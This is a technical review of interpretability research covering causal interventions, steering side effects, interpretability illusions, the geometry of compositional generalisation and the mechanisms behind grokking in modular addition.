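If someone learns that birds have a certain hormone, they can infer that robins have it too. Psychologists call this property inheritance and disagree about how people do it. People may use a stored hierarchy or judge how similar robins are to birds in general. In a 1998 study, Steven Sloman found that people extended a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agreed that both were birds.

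Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested four language models on this in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. Their questions used made-up properties, such as whether corgis are "daxable" given that dogs are, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. They used 2,016 pairs of a category and a member, and 2,016 pairs of a category and a non-member. Half of the non-members were as similar to the category as possible, and half as different as possible.

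One similarity measure came from people's choices in the odd-one-out task. On this measure, eagles score 0.95 for similarity to birds, bees 0.92, gazelles 0.87 and penguins 0.82. A model that relied only on similarity would extend a fact about birds to bees and gazelles before extending it to penguins.

The models mostly followed category membership, answering correctly 79 to 85 per cent of the time on pairs chosen by this measure. They usually leaned towards yes for members and no for non-members, whether similarity was high or low. But they were also more inclined to say yes when similarity was higher, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.68. Some of this correlation may come from category membership, since members tend to resemble their category.

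Rodriguez and colleagues then used Boundless DAS to look for a variable meaning "B is a kind of A". For example, suppose the base question is whether orchids share a property of birds, and the source question is whether robins do. Copying the variable from the source run into the base run should change the model's answer from no to yes. They found the variable most clearly at the last token of the second noun, in the middle layers. As a control, they trained the search to make the model output the unrelated words "chart" and "view" instead of yes and no, and the control always scored lower.

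To separate category from similarity, they trained the search on a balanced mix of pairs and tested it on pairs where the two conflict, meaning unusual members and similar non-members. These are the best IIA scores with the odd-one-out measure:

| Model | Balanced pairs | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 67% |

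With a similarity measure based on word use, the drop was only 3 to 5 percentage points. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of category membership and similarity are entangled. The scores may not fully support this conclusion. The IIA on balanced pairs is almost the same as the models' ordinary accuracy, and similarity also explains many of their ordinary mistakes, so the swap may fail on conflicting pairs partly because the models already get those questions wrong. Comparing IIA with ordinary accuracy on the conflicting pairs alone would help test this. Either way, these models do not consistently apply the rule that every member of a category inherits its properties.

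Reversing the question can also help distinguish the two explanations, because "is a kind of" holds in only one direction, while similarity usually holds in both. When Rodriguez and colleagues swapped the nouns, asking whether birds are daxable given that robins are, the models changed from yes to no in only 24 to 49 per cent of cases. Answering yes to the reversed question isn't always a mistake, because people also generalise from robins to birds, but it makes a yes to the original question weak evidence that the model used the hierarchy.

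They also repeated swaps that had worked, this time with the nouns reversed. In Gemma 2 9B, swaps at the second noun produced a yes only 7 or 8 per cent of the time, so the subspace there was sensitive to the direction of the relation. In Gemma 2 2B, the same swaps still produced a yes 71 to 77 per cent of the time, although a different prompt reduced this to 22 to 27 per cent.

A perfect score on a swap test doesn't establish that a subspace represents the relation itself. *Finding Alignments* reports a perfect match for a variable meaning that one word entails another, as "robin" entails "bird". But the variable's subspace broke down into parts that represented the identity of each word. A swap could therefore succeed by replacing the words, leaving later layers to work out how they relate. The variable for whether two objects are equal did not break down in this way. A good test for "is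 a kind of" therefore has to include checking what the parts of the subspace represent, as well as swapping it.

### Changing one concept without changing others

Interventions can also test whether a model treats two concepts as independent. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

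The autoencoders separated the concepts well by the usual observational measures. Most features responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a feature might affect its own concept too little, but would not affect other concepts much.

They chose the feature that best tracked each value of a concept, such as "science" for subject area, and set it to five times its highest normal activation. Probes on the last layer measured how the log-odds of every value changed. Their selectivity score compares the intended effect with the side effects:

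selectivity = |change in the target value| / Σ |changes in the values of other concepts|

Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the autoencoder, the language model and the training data. For "science", the other concepts have seven values in total (two for voice, two for tense and three for sentiment), so a selectivity of 0.3 would mean that the average side effect was nearly half as large as the intended effect. Some features were much more selective, but the observational scores had not revealed the problem.

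Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The sum of the separate effects predicted the combined effect almost exactly, with R² values from 0.98 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The features therefore did not interact, though each still changed several concepts.

This can happen even when two features are orthogonal. Suppose the sentiment feature has the vector (1, 0) and the tense feature has (0, 1), but later layers read tense along (0.5, 1). Adding the sentiment vector raises the tense reading by 0.5, and adding the tense vector raises it by 1. Adding both raises it by 1.5, the sum of the separate effects. The side effect depends on how later layers read the feature vectors, so the angle between those vectors doesn't reveal it.

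Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion about refusal in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They found several directions that control whether a model refuses a request, and showed that orthogonal directions are not necessarily independent under intervention. They therefore proposed a stricter definition of independence that accounts for the effects of interventions.

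Mueller and colleagues steered features at five times their highest normal activation, so the side effects may be larger than those of gentler steering. They also tried another way of choosing features, since the best detector of a concept is not always the best feature for steering it. They tested only four concepts, in simple sentences. The experiment is good evidence that steering separate features can fail to control concepts separately, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

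### Swaps that open an unused pathway

If swapping a subspace's values changes the output as predicted, that does not prove that the network normally uses the subspace. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that a swap can activate a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs.

A network that should output its input x might have three neurons that hold (x, 0, x), with the output equal to twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron contains x but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero, so the output comes only from the third.

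Now swap along the diagonal of the first two neurons, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5:

| | Neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Source | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Base after the swap | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The swap takes information from a neuron that does not affect the output and puts it into one that is normally inactive. This changes the output from 1 to 5, as would happen if the subspace held x and the network used it. The same is true for any two inputs, so testing the subspace on new inputs would not distinguish the two cases.

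Swapping the neurons one at a time would expose it, because swapping the first or second alone leaves the output at 1, while swapping the third changes it to 5. Another warning sign is that the second neuron takes the value 2, which it never does on an ordinary input. Each half of an interchange intervention comes from a real run, but there may be no input that could produce the combination.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also rules out explanations that seem right. They attributed the apparent illusions in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. Geiger, one of the developers of DAS, is an author of both papers. The reply leaves it less clear how common such illusions are in practice, but the three-neuron network still shows that IIA alone cannot rule them out.

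### Maps that do the work themselves

DAS allows only rotations and similar linear maps. More flexible maps could capture variables that a network stores non-linearly, but in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with no limit on the map, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for a task that the network solves.

The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different activations at each layer. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the exact inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and output activations that produce this answer. The proof also assumes that every layer can produce every possible answer and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers. Under these conditions, a perfect match is no evidence of how the network works, because the map can carry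 out the algorithm itself.

Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The simple model has one variable, which records whether the first or second name is repeated. With a flexible map, IIA reached 100 per cent on language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

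The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object can count as running almost any program. Geiger and colleagues accept that the permitted maps need limits, and argue that these limits should depend on the purpose of the explanation, especially generalisation and prediction. They note that most interpretability research assumes linear maps, and that as of 2025 nobody had found a non-linear causal variable in a large pretrained language model. But some small networks store information non-linearly, so the linearity assumption could fail.

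Linear maps gave more plausible results in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. As a language model with 410 million parameters learned the task, the maps' interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. But their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

### What held-out inputs add

A map that has memorised its training examples should fail on new ones, but whether it does depends on what is new about them. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training, and random networks still scored 100 per cent. When they used entirely different names in the test sentences, the match disappeared in the random network. In the trained network, it remained perfect with the flexible map and fairly high with a linear one.

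Wu and colleagues had seen a similar contrast. In a random network of the same design as Alpaca, Boundless DAS reached up to 69 per cent IIA, about the same as always guessing the most common answer, and IIA fell to zero when they changed the task's details. In Alpaca, IIA stayed at about 95 per cent when they trained the search on the range 5.49 to 8.49 dollars and tested it on 2.51 to 5.51. It was still 83 per cent, close to Alpaca's own accuracy, when they put unrelated text before the question or replaced "yes" and "no" with "True" and "False".

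These tests give some evidence about whether the relation holds on new data, but only for modest changes to one task. They do not establish that the model's answers will be right. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question by using internal causal variables to predict whether answers are correct.

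An experiment in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) does not train a map. Zhou gave language models short lists of facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth". To get a steering vector, Zhou measured how a model's representation changed when the question moved from the first fact to the second, and averaged this change over many lists. Adding the vector to a question about Petra should make the model answer "amaranth", even though the vector came from lists with other names and foods. Because the vector is just an average, it has much less capacity than a trained map to learn the task itself.

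With four facts per list and vectors for every pair of positions, Qwen gave the intended answer in 84 per cent of cases, Gemma in 54 per cent and Llama in 36 per cent. Random vectors of the same length almost never worked. When the first fact had two subjects, as in "Alice and Bob eat the apple", vectors based on the order of facts worked 65 per cent of the time in Qwen, while vectors based on the order of names never worked. The models therefore seem to find a fact partly by its position in the list, not just by the name in the question. Zhou also found that the representations of later positions lie closer together, which may explain why other researchers found that locating facts by position is less reliable in the middle of long lists.

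## Whether concept geometry supports new combinations

A model trained on red circles, blue circles and red squares should also recognise a blue square if it treats colour and shape as independent. Researchers call this compositional generalisation, and models need it because no dataset covers every combination. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that many plausible pairs, such as "melted apple", are rare or missing even in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images.

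Steering experiments test whether changing one concept disturbs another, which is a separate question from whether a rule learned on old combinations of concepts extends to new ones. Whether the rule extends depends partly on how the model's representations arrange those combinations.

### Why a sum of parts carries over

Suppose that a model represents an image by adding a vector for its shape to a vector for its colour:

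x = s(shape) + c(colour)

If "circle" and "red" are both at (0, 0), "square" is at (2, 0) and "blue" is at (0, 2), adding the shape and colour vectors gives the plain sum column in the table. The other two columns show arrangements that cause problems.

| Image | Plain sum | Tilted sum | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue circle | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
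| Red square | (2, 0) | (2, −3) | (2, 0) |
| Blue square | (2, 2) | (2, −1) | (4, −1) |

A colour probe trained only on circles learns to classify a point as blue when its second number is above 1. With the plain sum, the probe also classifies both squares correctly, because the step from red to blue is the same for squares as for circles. The four points form a parallelogram, a pattern that also appears in small networks trained on arithmetic.

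In the interaction column, the blue square has an extra term that neither its shape nor its colour explains:

x = s(shape) + c(colour) + i(shape, colour)

Here i is (2, −3) for blue squares and zero for everything else. The second number for a blue square is now −1, so the probe classifies it as red.

The tilted sum has no extra term, and the step from red to blue is still (0, 2) for both shapes. But the step from circle to square is (2, −3), which lowers the second coordinate, the one the probe uses, so the probe classifies every square as red. A sum of parts is safest when the steps for different concepts are at right angles.

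In all three cases, a linear probe trained on all four kinds of image can tell blue from red without error, so ordinary probe accuracy can't show which arrangement will generalise to new combinations.

### Measuring whether a concept carries over

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) defined two scores that can show whether concept geometry supports new combinations, in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They developed the scores for recordings from monkeys' brains, but the scores work equally well on artificial networks.

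The first measure, cross-condition generalisation performance, tests a classifier on whole kinds of input that were left out of its training. Bernardi and colleagues used eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. For each split, they trained a linear classifier on three conditions from each group and tested it on the remaining two. The score is the average accuracy over all choices of held-out conditions. An ordinary probe test holds out only individual examples, so the probe's training covers every condition.

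The parallelism score compares a concept's direction in different contexts. The analyst pairs each condition p on one side of a grouping with a condition n on the other, and finds the direction from one to the other:

vᵢ = (f(pᵢ) − f(nᵢ)) / ‖f(pᵢ) − f(nᵢ)‖

Here f is the average representation of a condition. With four pairs, the score is the average cosine between their directions, for the pairing that makes it highest:

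PS = max over pairings of (1/6) Σ vᵢ · vⱼ

The sum runs over the six ways of choosing two of the four directions. Picking the best of 24 pairings raises the score a little even when there is no structure, so the analyst has to compare the score with those from shuffled data, as Bernardi and colleagues did.

Simple versions of the two scores give these results for colour in the invented example:

| | Plain sum | Tilted sum | Interaction |
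|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on all four kinds of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe trained on one shape, tested on the other | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Cosine between the two colour directions | 1 | 1 | −0.45 |

The tilted sum shows why a high parallelism score does not guarantee transfer. Bernardi and colleagues give the same warning and add that transfer can also fail if the held-out conditions lie much closer together than the training conditions.

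They tried both scores on a small network that classified handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as small or large. Linear probes on its last hidden layer could read almost any of the 35 ways to split the digits into two groups of four, including arbitrary ones such as 1, 2, 4 and 7 against the rest. Only the probes for odd–even and small–large did better than chance on held-out digits. The new scores therefore identified the two concepts the network had learned to report, which ordinary probe accuracy could not.

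However, the held-out digits were new only to the probe, because the network had learned from labelled examples of all eight digits. Nothing in its training would let it classify an unfamiliar 9 as odd, however well its probes transfer.

The monkeys had learned the correct action for each of four pictures, and from time to time all the correct actions reversed without warning. In one brain area, an ordinary decoder identified the current rule with about 90 per cent accuracy, while cross-condition performance was at chance, as in the interaction column. When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition performance for the rule fell by 0.07 to 0.11, while ordinary decoding fell by 0.05 to 0.07, which was not significant. This suggests that behaviour depends on the geometry, but the contrast is weak because the two falls were nearly equal in two of the three brain areas and the estimates for ordinary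 decoding were much noisier.

### The same scores in language models

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave a text version of this task to eleven Llama and Qwen models. Each prompt listed made-up words such as "baf" with the correct response, left or right, and a reward. All the correct responses reversed at unannounced points. A model that infers the switch from one error, instead of learning each word separately, can then respond correctly to words it has not yet seen under the new rule.

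Zeng and Wang counted a session as successful if accuracy on the first such word was above chance. Cross-condition performance for the rule was 0.85 in successful sessions and 0.75 in the others, and the parallelism scores were 0.50 and 0.41. Ordinary decoding was also better in successful sessions, at 0.86 compared with 0.79, so the rule was easier to read overall. Larger models succeeded more often and tended to have clearer geometry, so part of the difference may be between models rather than between sessions.

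The training experiments provide better evidence. One trained the models only to make the directions for rule, response and outcome more parallel, not to predict the task's text. The share of successful sessions rose from 16 to 43 per cent. Applying this training to the upper layers raised accuracy on the first new word by 21 percentage points, while applying it to the lower layers had little effect. The training uses labels for the hidden rule, so it may also have taught the models to track that rule more closely. Repeating it with shuffled labels would help show whether the gains came from the more parallel directions or from better tracking of the rule.

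Ordinary training on examples of the task worked even better, succeeding in 76 per cent of sessions. It also raised the parallelism score from 0.48 to 0.64, although the training objective did not include geometry.

### What the early studies found

Researchers had hoped for years that separating concepts would help models generalise to new combinations. In a disentangled representation, each part changes with only one factor, such as shape, colour or size. Many early attempts to learn such representations used variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the image from it. An added penalty encourages the numbers to vary independently.

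Montero and colleagues tested in 2021 and in later work whether more disentangled networks handle new combinations better. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) summarises their answer as "not necessarily", but notes that they studied only unsupervised networks and networks that divide a scene into objects. According to *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023), both Montero and colleagues and a separate study by Xu and colleagues found that disentanglement in variational autoencoders was uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, with compositional generalisation.

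*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) reports a broader comparison of 17 methods and more than 2,000 models. Some of the tests used new combinations, such as small squares and large hearts after training on large squares and small hearts. Others used new values, such as large objects after training on small and medium ones. All the models struggled, including those trained with labels. When one factor took a value outside the training range, the models tended to predict a value inside it, but their predictions for the other factors stayed fairly accurate.

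The models therefore separated the factors to some degree, but this didn't help them with the factor that was new. This failure is less surprising for new values than for new combinations, because the additive argument only covers values in the training data.

These results also leave open whether the networks were disentangled on unseen combinations. Schott and colleagues point out that the mathematical guarantees for disentangling methods apply only to the training distribution. A network could keep shape and colour apart in every combination it has seen, yet mix them in a new one, such as a blue square. Measuring disentanglement on familiar images would not reveal this.

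### More combinations or more images

Uselis and colleagues looked for training data that would produce the additive structure. They trained image classifiers from scratch on pairs of concepts, such as digit and colour, and controlled how many of the possible pairs appeared in training. In one test, each concept had three values, and each value appeared with two of its three possible partners. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent on familiar pairs, but for handwritten digits it dropped by around 78 per cent on new pairs. For some other concepts, such as orientation in one dataset, it dropped by only a few per cent.

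Using four times as many images of the same pairs didn't close the gap, but adding new pairs helped a great deal. To see why, Uselis and colleagues measured how well a sum of parts fits the representations:

R² = 1 − Σ‖f(x) − s − c‖² / Σ‖f(x) − f̄‖²

Here f̄ is the average representation, and a perfect sum gives 1. They describe three stages:

- With less than 10 per cent of the pairs in training, even a probe trained on all pairs read the concepts poorly, and accuracy on new pairs was at chance.
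- With 25 to 75 per cent, such a probe could read the concepts perfectly, but the classifier's own accuracy on new pairs was only 60 to 80 per cent.
- With more than 75 per cent, R² exceeded 0.8, the steps for different concepts were nearly orthogonal, and accuracy on new pairs was above 90 per cent on most datasets.

The middle stage resembles the interaction column. A probe can find the concepts if it has examples of every pair, but a rule learned on some pairs does not reliably apply to the rest.

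Uselis and colleagues also prove that with a perfect sum of parts, two partners per value can be enough, provided the vectors for the values are sufficiently independent. Suppose a model has seen red and blue circles, blue and green squares, and green and red triangles. It has never seen a red square, but the representation must be

red square = blue square − (blue circle − red circle)

Subtracting the red circle's representation from the blue circle's gives the step from red to blue. Subtracting that step from the blue square's representation gives the missing red square. The same method gives the green circle and the blue triangle.

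Large pretrained models have some of this structure. Uselis and colleagues recovered some concepts from a model's representations with more than 90 per cent accuracy on new pairs when each value had two partners. CLIP, which learns from captioned images, did best on colour, while DINOv2, which learns from images alone, did best on shape. No model achieved near-perfect transfer on every concept.

### How much of the structure a model needs

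In a later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, the same researchers (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) ask what a representation must look like if linear probes trained on some combinations of concept values work on all of them. They prove that, for concepts with two values and standard training, the representation must be a sum of parts, one for each concept, and that changes to different concepts must move it in orthogonal directions. They also prove that a representation with this structure is enough for the probes to work on all combinations.

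The proof makes the strong assumption that probes trained on different permitted selections of combinations give exactly the same probabilities, not just the right answers. Without that assumption, the structure can be looser. If the step from circle to square in the invented example were (2, −0.5), it would not be orthogonal to the colour step, but a colour probe trained on circles would still classify both squares correctly, though with different confidence. The "requires" in the title therefore describes an ideal, and a real model can generalise with a structure that only approximates it.

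They also show that linear probes can read every combination only if the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are concepts. Sparse autoencoder dictionaries often have many more features than the model has dimensions, so these features can't all be concepts that combine freely.

To test real models, Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10 per cent of the combinations in three datasets and tested them on another 10 per cent. A sum of parts explained a moderate share of the variation in pretrained models (R² between 0.4 and 0.6, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline). The average cosine between steps for different concepts was about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. On all three datasets, models with a higher R² were more accurate on the unseen combinations.

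This is the most direct evidence that additive structure accompanies compositional generalisation, but it has two limits for forecasting failures. The R² calculation used images of all the combinations, including those in the test, so it diagnoses failures more than it predicts them. An inspector would need to measure the fit on familiar combinations alone and then check whether it forecasts accuracy on new ones. Also, although the test combinations were new to the probes, the pretrained models' own training data may have included similar ones.

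### When the structure is there but the answer is wrong

A model can represent a new combination correctly and still produce the wrong answer. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, isolate this problem by fixing the representation and training only the readout, the step that turns the representation into an answer. Their theory assumes that the representation is compositional, with the similarity of two inputs depending only on how many components they share.

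For a familiar pair of components z₁ and z₂, the trained model's answer has three terms:

f = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

The model's output for a pair of inputs is the sum of three terms, one for each input and one for that particular pair. A new pair has no term of its own, so the model can only add the terms for the two inputs. It can learn to add two numbers this way, but it can't learn to infer that A and C belong to the same group because A goes with B and B goes with C.

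Even when a sum is the right answer, training can give part of the work to the pair term, which is then missing for new pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. In one example, the model adds numbers from −4 to 4 after training on every pair that includes a zero. They prove that its answers for new pairs equal the correct sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

p is the number of values that appear with every partner in training, here 1. S is the share of the representation that encodes each of the two numbers on its own. If S is 0.4, the remaining 0.2 encodes the specific pair, m is 0.67, and the model answers 4 for 3 + 3. If S is 0.5, nothing encodes the pair and the model answers correctly.

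Another failure comes from shortcuts in the training data. In one task, each input has a context and two features, and each feature belongs to class 1 or class 2. The answer is the first feature's class in context A and the second's in context B. If the training data omits every input whose first feature is in class 2 and whose second is in class 1, then always answering 1 in context A and 2 in context B is right for two-thirds of the training data but wrong for every omitted input.

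Models that relied on this shortcut and memorised the exceptions got 0 per cent of the new cases right, while others got 100 per cent. The outcome depended on how strongly the representation encoded single components, pairs and whole inputs. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this could explain why studies of disentanglement disagreed.

The same problems appeared in ordinary image networks, which also learn their own representations. These networks did worse than chance on the hardest version of the context task. On addition, their answers for new pairs were too small. When two digits were placed closer together in an image, a convolutional network treated them more as a unit and its answers shrank further, as the theory predicts.

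### Judging whether two objects are the same

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied both kinds of failure in vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. In one task, the models judged whether two objects had the same shape and colour. In a harder task, they judged whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, for example whether the objects differed within each pair.

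After fine-tuning, CLIP and DINOv2 reached at least 97 per cent accuracy on two object-comparison tasks. Using Distributed Alignment Search, Lepori and colleagues found separate subspaces for shape and colour in the early layers, so they could swap an object's colour without changing its shape. Later layers compared the objects. This comparison still worked fairly well when the researchers replaced the vector for a colour or shape with the sum of two familiar ones, but it failed with random vectors. It therefore generalised to some extent, but still depended on the vectors being similar to those the model normally produced.

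The researchers then fine-tuned six models on images in which each shape appeared in only two colours. Models that represented shape and colour more separately did better on new pairings, and on entirely new shapes and colours. This correlation is based on very few models, and part of it may come from how separation was measured, since swaps also fail when a model is bad at the task.

Lepori and colleagues avoided this problem by training models from scratch with one or both of two additional objectives. One made shape readable from half of an early representation and colour from the other half. The other encouraged the model to process each object, then compare the objects within each pair, then compare the pairs.

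| Task | Additional objective | Familiar pairings | New pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | None | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Same or different | Separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Same or different | Process in stages | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Compare two pairs | None | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Compare two pairs | Separate shape and colour | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Compare two pairs | Process in stages | 50.1% | 50.1% |
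| Compare two pairs | Both | 94.1% | 77.4% |

On the harder task, training the model to separate shape and colour barely helped until it also learned to compare objects in stages. If that training did separate the two concepts, the models without staged comparison had the structure but did not use it. Staged comparison was not enough by itself either, which suggests that it lacked suitable representations to compare.

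In most of these failures, the models had not learned the task at all, since those without additional objectives also did badly on their training images. The gap in accuracy between familiar and new pairings is more relevant to generalisation. On the simpler task, this gap was 8.5 points with the objective that separates shape and colour, but only 1.6 points with the one for processing in stages. Separating the concepts raised accuracy, but accuracy was still lower on new pairings.

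Even with both objectives, accuracy on the harder task fell by almost 17 points on new pairings. The early layers may have mixed shape and colour in the new pairings, or the later layers may have compared well-separated representations badly. One could test this by training shape and colour probes on familiar pairings and applying them to the new images that the model got wrong. If the probes also fail, the early layers did not keep shape and colour separate in those images, whereas if they succeed, the fault probably lies in how the later layers use the representations.

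## Small tasks in which the learned structure can be worked out in full

Researchers can measure how closely a model's representations of shapes and colours fit a sum of parts, but they can rarely say exactly how the network reaches its answer. They get much closer with small networks that learn an arithmetic table, because the mathematical relations between the inputs are known and there are few enough inputs to check them all.

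### Learning addition from part of the table

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, trained small networks to add whole numbers, using only some of the possible pairs for training. They wanted to explain grokking, in which a network gets its training examples right early but gets unseen examples right only much later. Each network gives every number i a vector Eᵢ, which training adjusts. To add two numbers, the network sums their vectors and passes the result to a decoder, which outputs the answer.

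Suppose that training has arranged the vectors so that

E₁ + E₄ = E₂ + E₃

If the vectors for 1 and 4 have the same sum as the vectors for 2 and 3, the decoder receives the same point for 1 + 4 as for 2 + 3 and has to give the same answer to both. If it has learned that 1 + 4 is 5, it will also get 2 + 3 right without having seen it. The four vectors then form a parallelogram, which is degenerate if they lie on one line.

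The representation quality index is the share of possible parallelograms that the network has formed:

RQI = parallelograms formed / parallelograms possible

For the numbers 0 to 3, three equalities are possible: 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, 0 + 3 = 1 + 2, and 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. If a network places the four numbers at 0, 1, 2 and 4 on a line, only the first equality holds for their positions, so the index is 1/3. If it spaces them evenly, all three hold and the index is 1.

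Liu and colleagues also used the parallelograms to predict accuracy. They predicted that the network would answer a pair correctly if the pair was in the training data or formed a parallelogram with one that was. This calculation uses the network's vectors and the list of training pairs, but not its answers to unseen pairs, so it forecasts the network's own accuracy, whereas cross-condition scores measure how well a probe transfers. For the numbers 0 to 9, represented by one-dimensional vectors, they report that predicted and measured accuracy agreed well. They show this in a plot but give no summary figure, such as an average error.

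A perfect index doesn't guarantee high accuracy. In one of their examples, with the numbers 0 to 5, these seven of the 21 possible pairs are enough to force the numbers into an evenly spaced line: 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 4, 1 + 3, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 3 + 3. But the decoder learns only the answers 2, 4 and 6 from them, so 2 + 2 is the only unseen pair it can get right. The predicted accuracy is therefore 8/21, or 38 per cent, although the index is 1.

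The forecast also worked under favourable conditions, because Liu and colleagues built the summing of vectors into the network, so it had to use the arrangement they were measuring. They warn that with longer vectors the index can be close to zero even in a network that generalises well, because the decoder may ignore the dimensions that are out of order. When they switched from addition to rearrangements of three objects, the predicted accuracy was only a lower bound, so those networks must also have had some other way to generalise.

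### Adding on a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. They then worked out from its weights and activations how it did the addition.

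The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It stores the position as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and combines two positions using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

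This works for every pair, whether or not it was in the training data, because the identities hold for all angles. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Since 113 is prime, that happens only when c is the correct remainder.

A single circle leaves a very small margin, because the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. The network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

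The formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network clearly worse, while removing everything else from the scores reduced its loss by 70 per cent. This evidence is unusually complete because the relation is present, the network uses it, and a mathematical argument explains why it extends to unseen pairs. But the unseen pairs come from the same table as the training pairs, so they are in-distribution. Other tasks, such as matching brackets, allow tests on less familiar inputs.

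### What happens before the jump in accuracy

Nanda and colleagues' network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose to nearly 100 per cent. They tracked its internal changes with two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss after removing everything except the five key frequencies from its scores. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs after removing only those five frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

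| Phase | Epochs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss fell, with or without the key frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while test loss stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The network shed its memorised answers, and test loss suddenly dropped |

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, causes the cleanup. The circular method can work with smaller weights than memorising needs, so the penalty favours it once it works. Without weight decay or some similar constraint, the networks did not grok.

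The general method was therefore developing for thousands of epochs before it showed up in test accuracy. This is encouraging for efforts to learn about generalisation from a model's internals. However, Nanda and colleagues could calculate both measures only after they knew which frequencies the finished network used, and they say they had no way to predict when test accuracy would jump.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and the same method, based on trigonometric identities, in a very different kind of network, an image generator that receives and produces numbers as pictures.

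### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that some networks add on a circle in another way. They call the method that Nanda and colleagues found the clock, because it adds angles. In the pizza method, the network takes the point halfway between the two inputs, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line. The scores are

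clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. On an ordinary 12-hour dial, the right answer gets these scores for four pairs that add up to 8:

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

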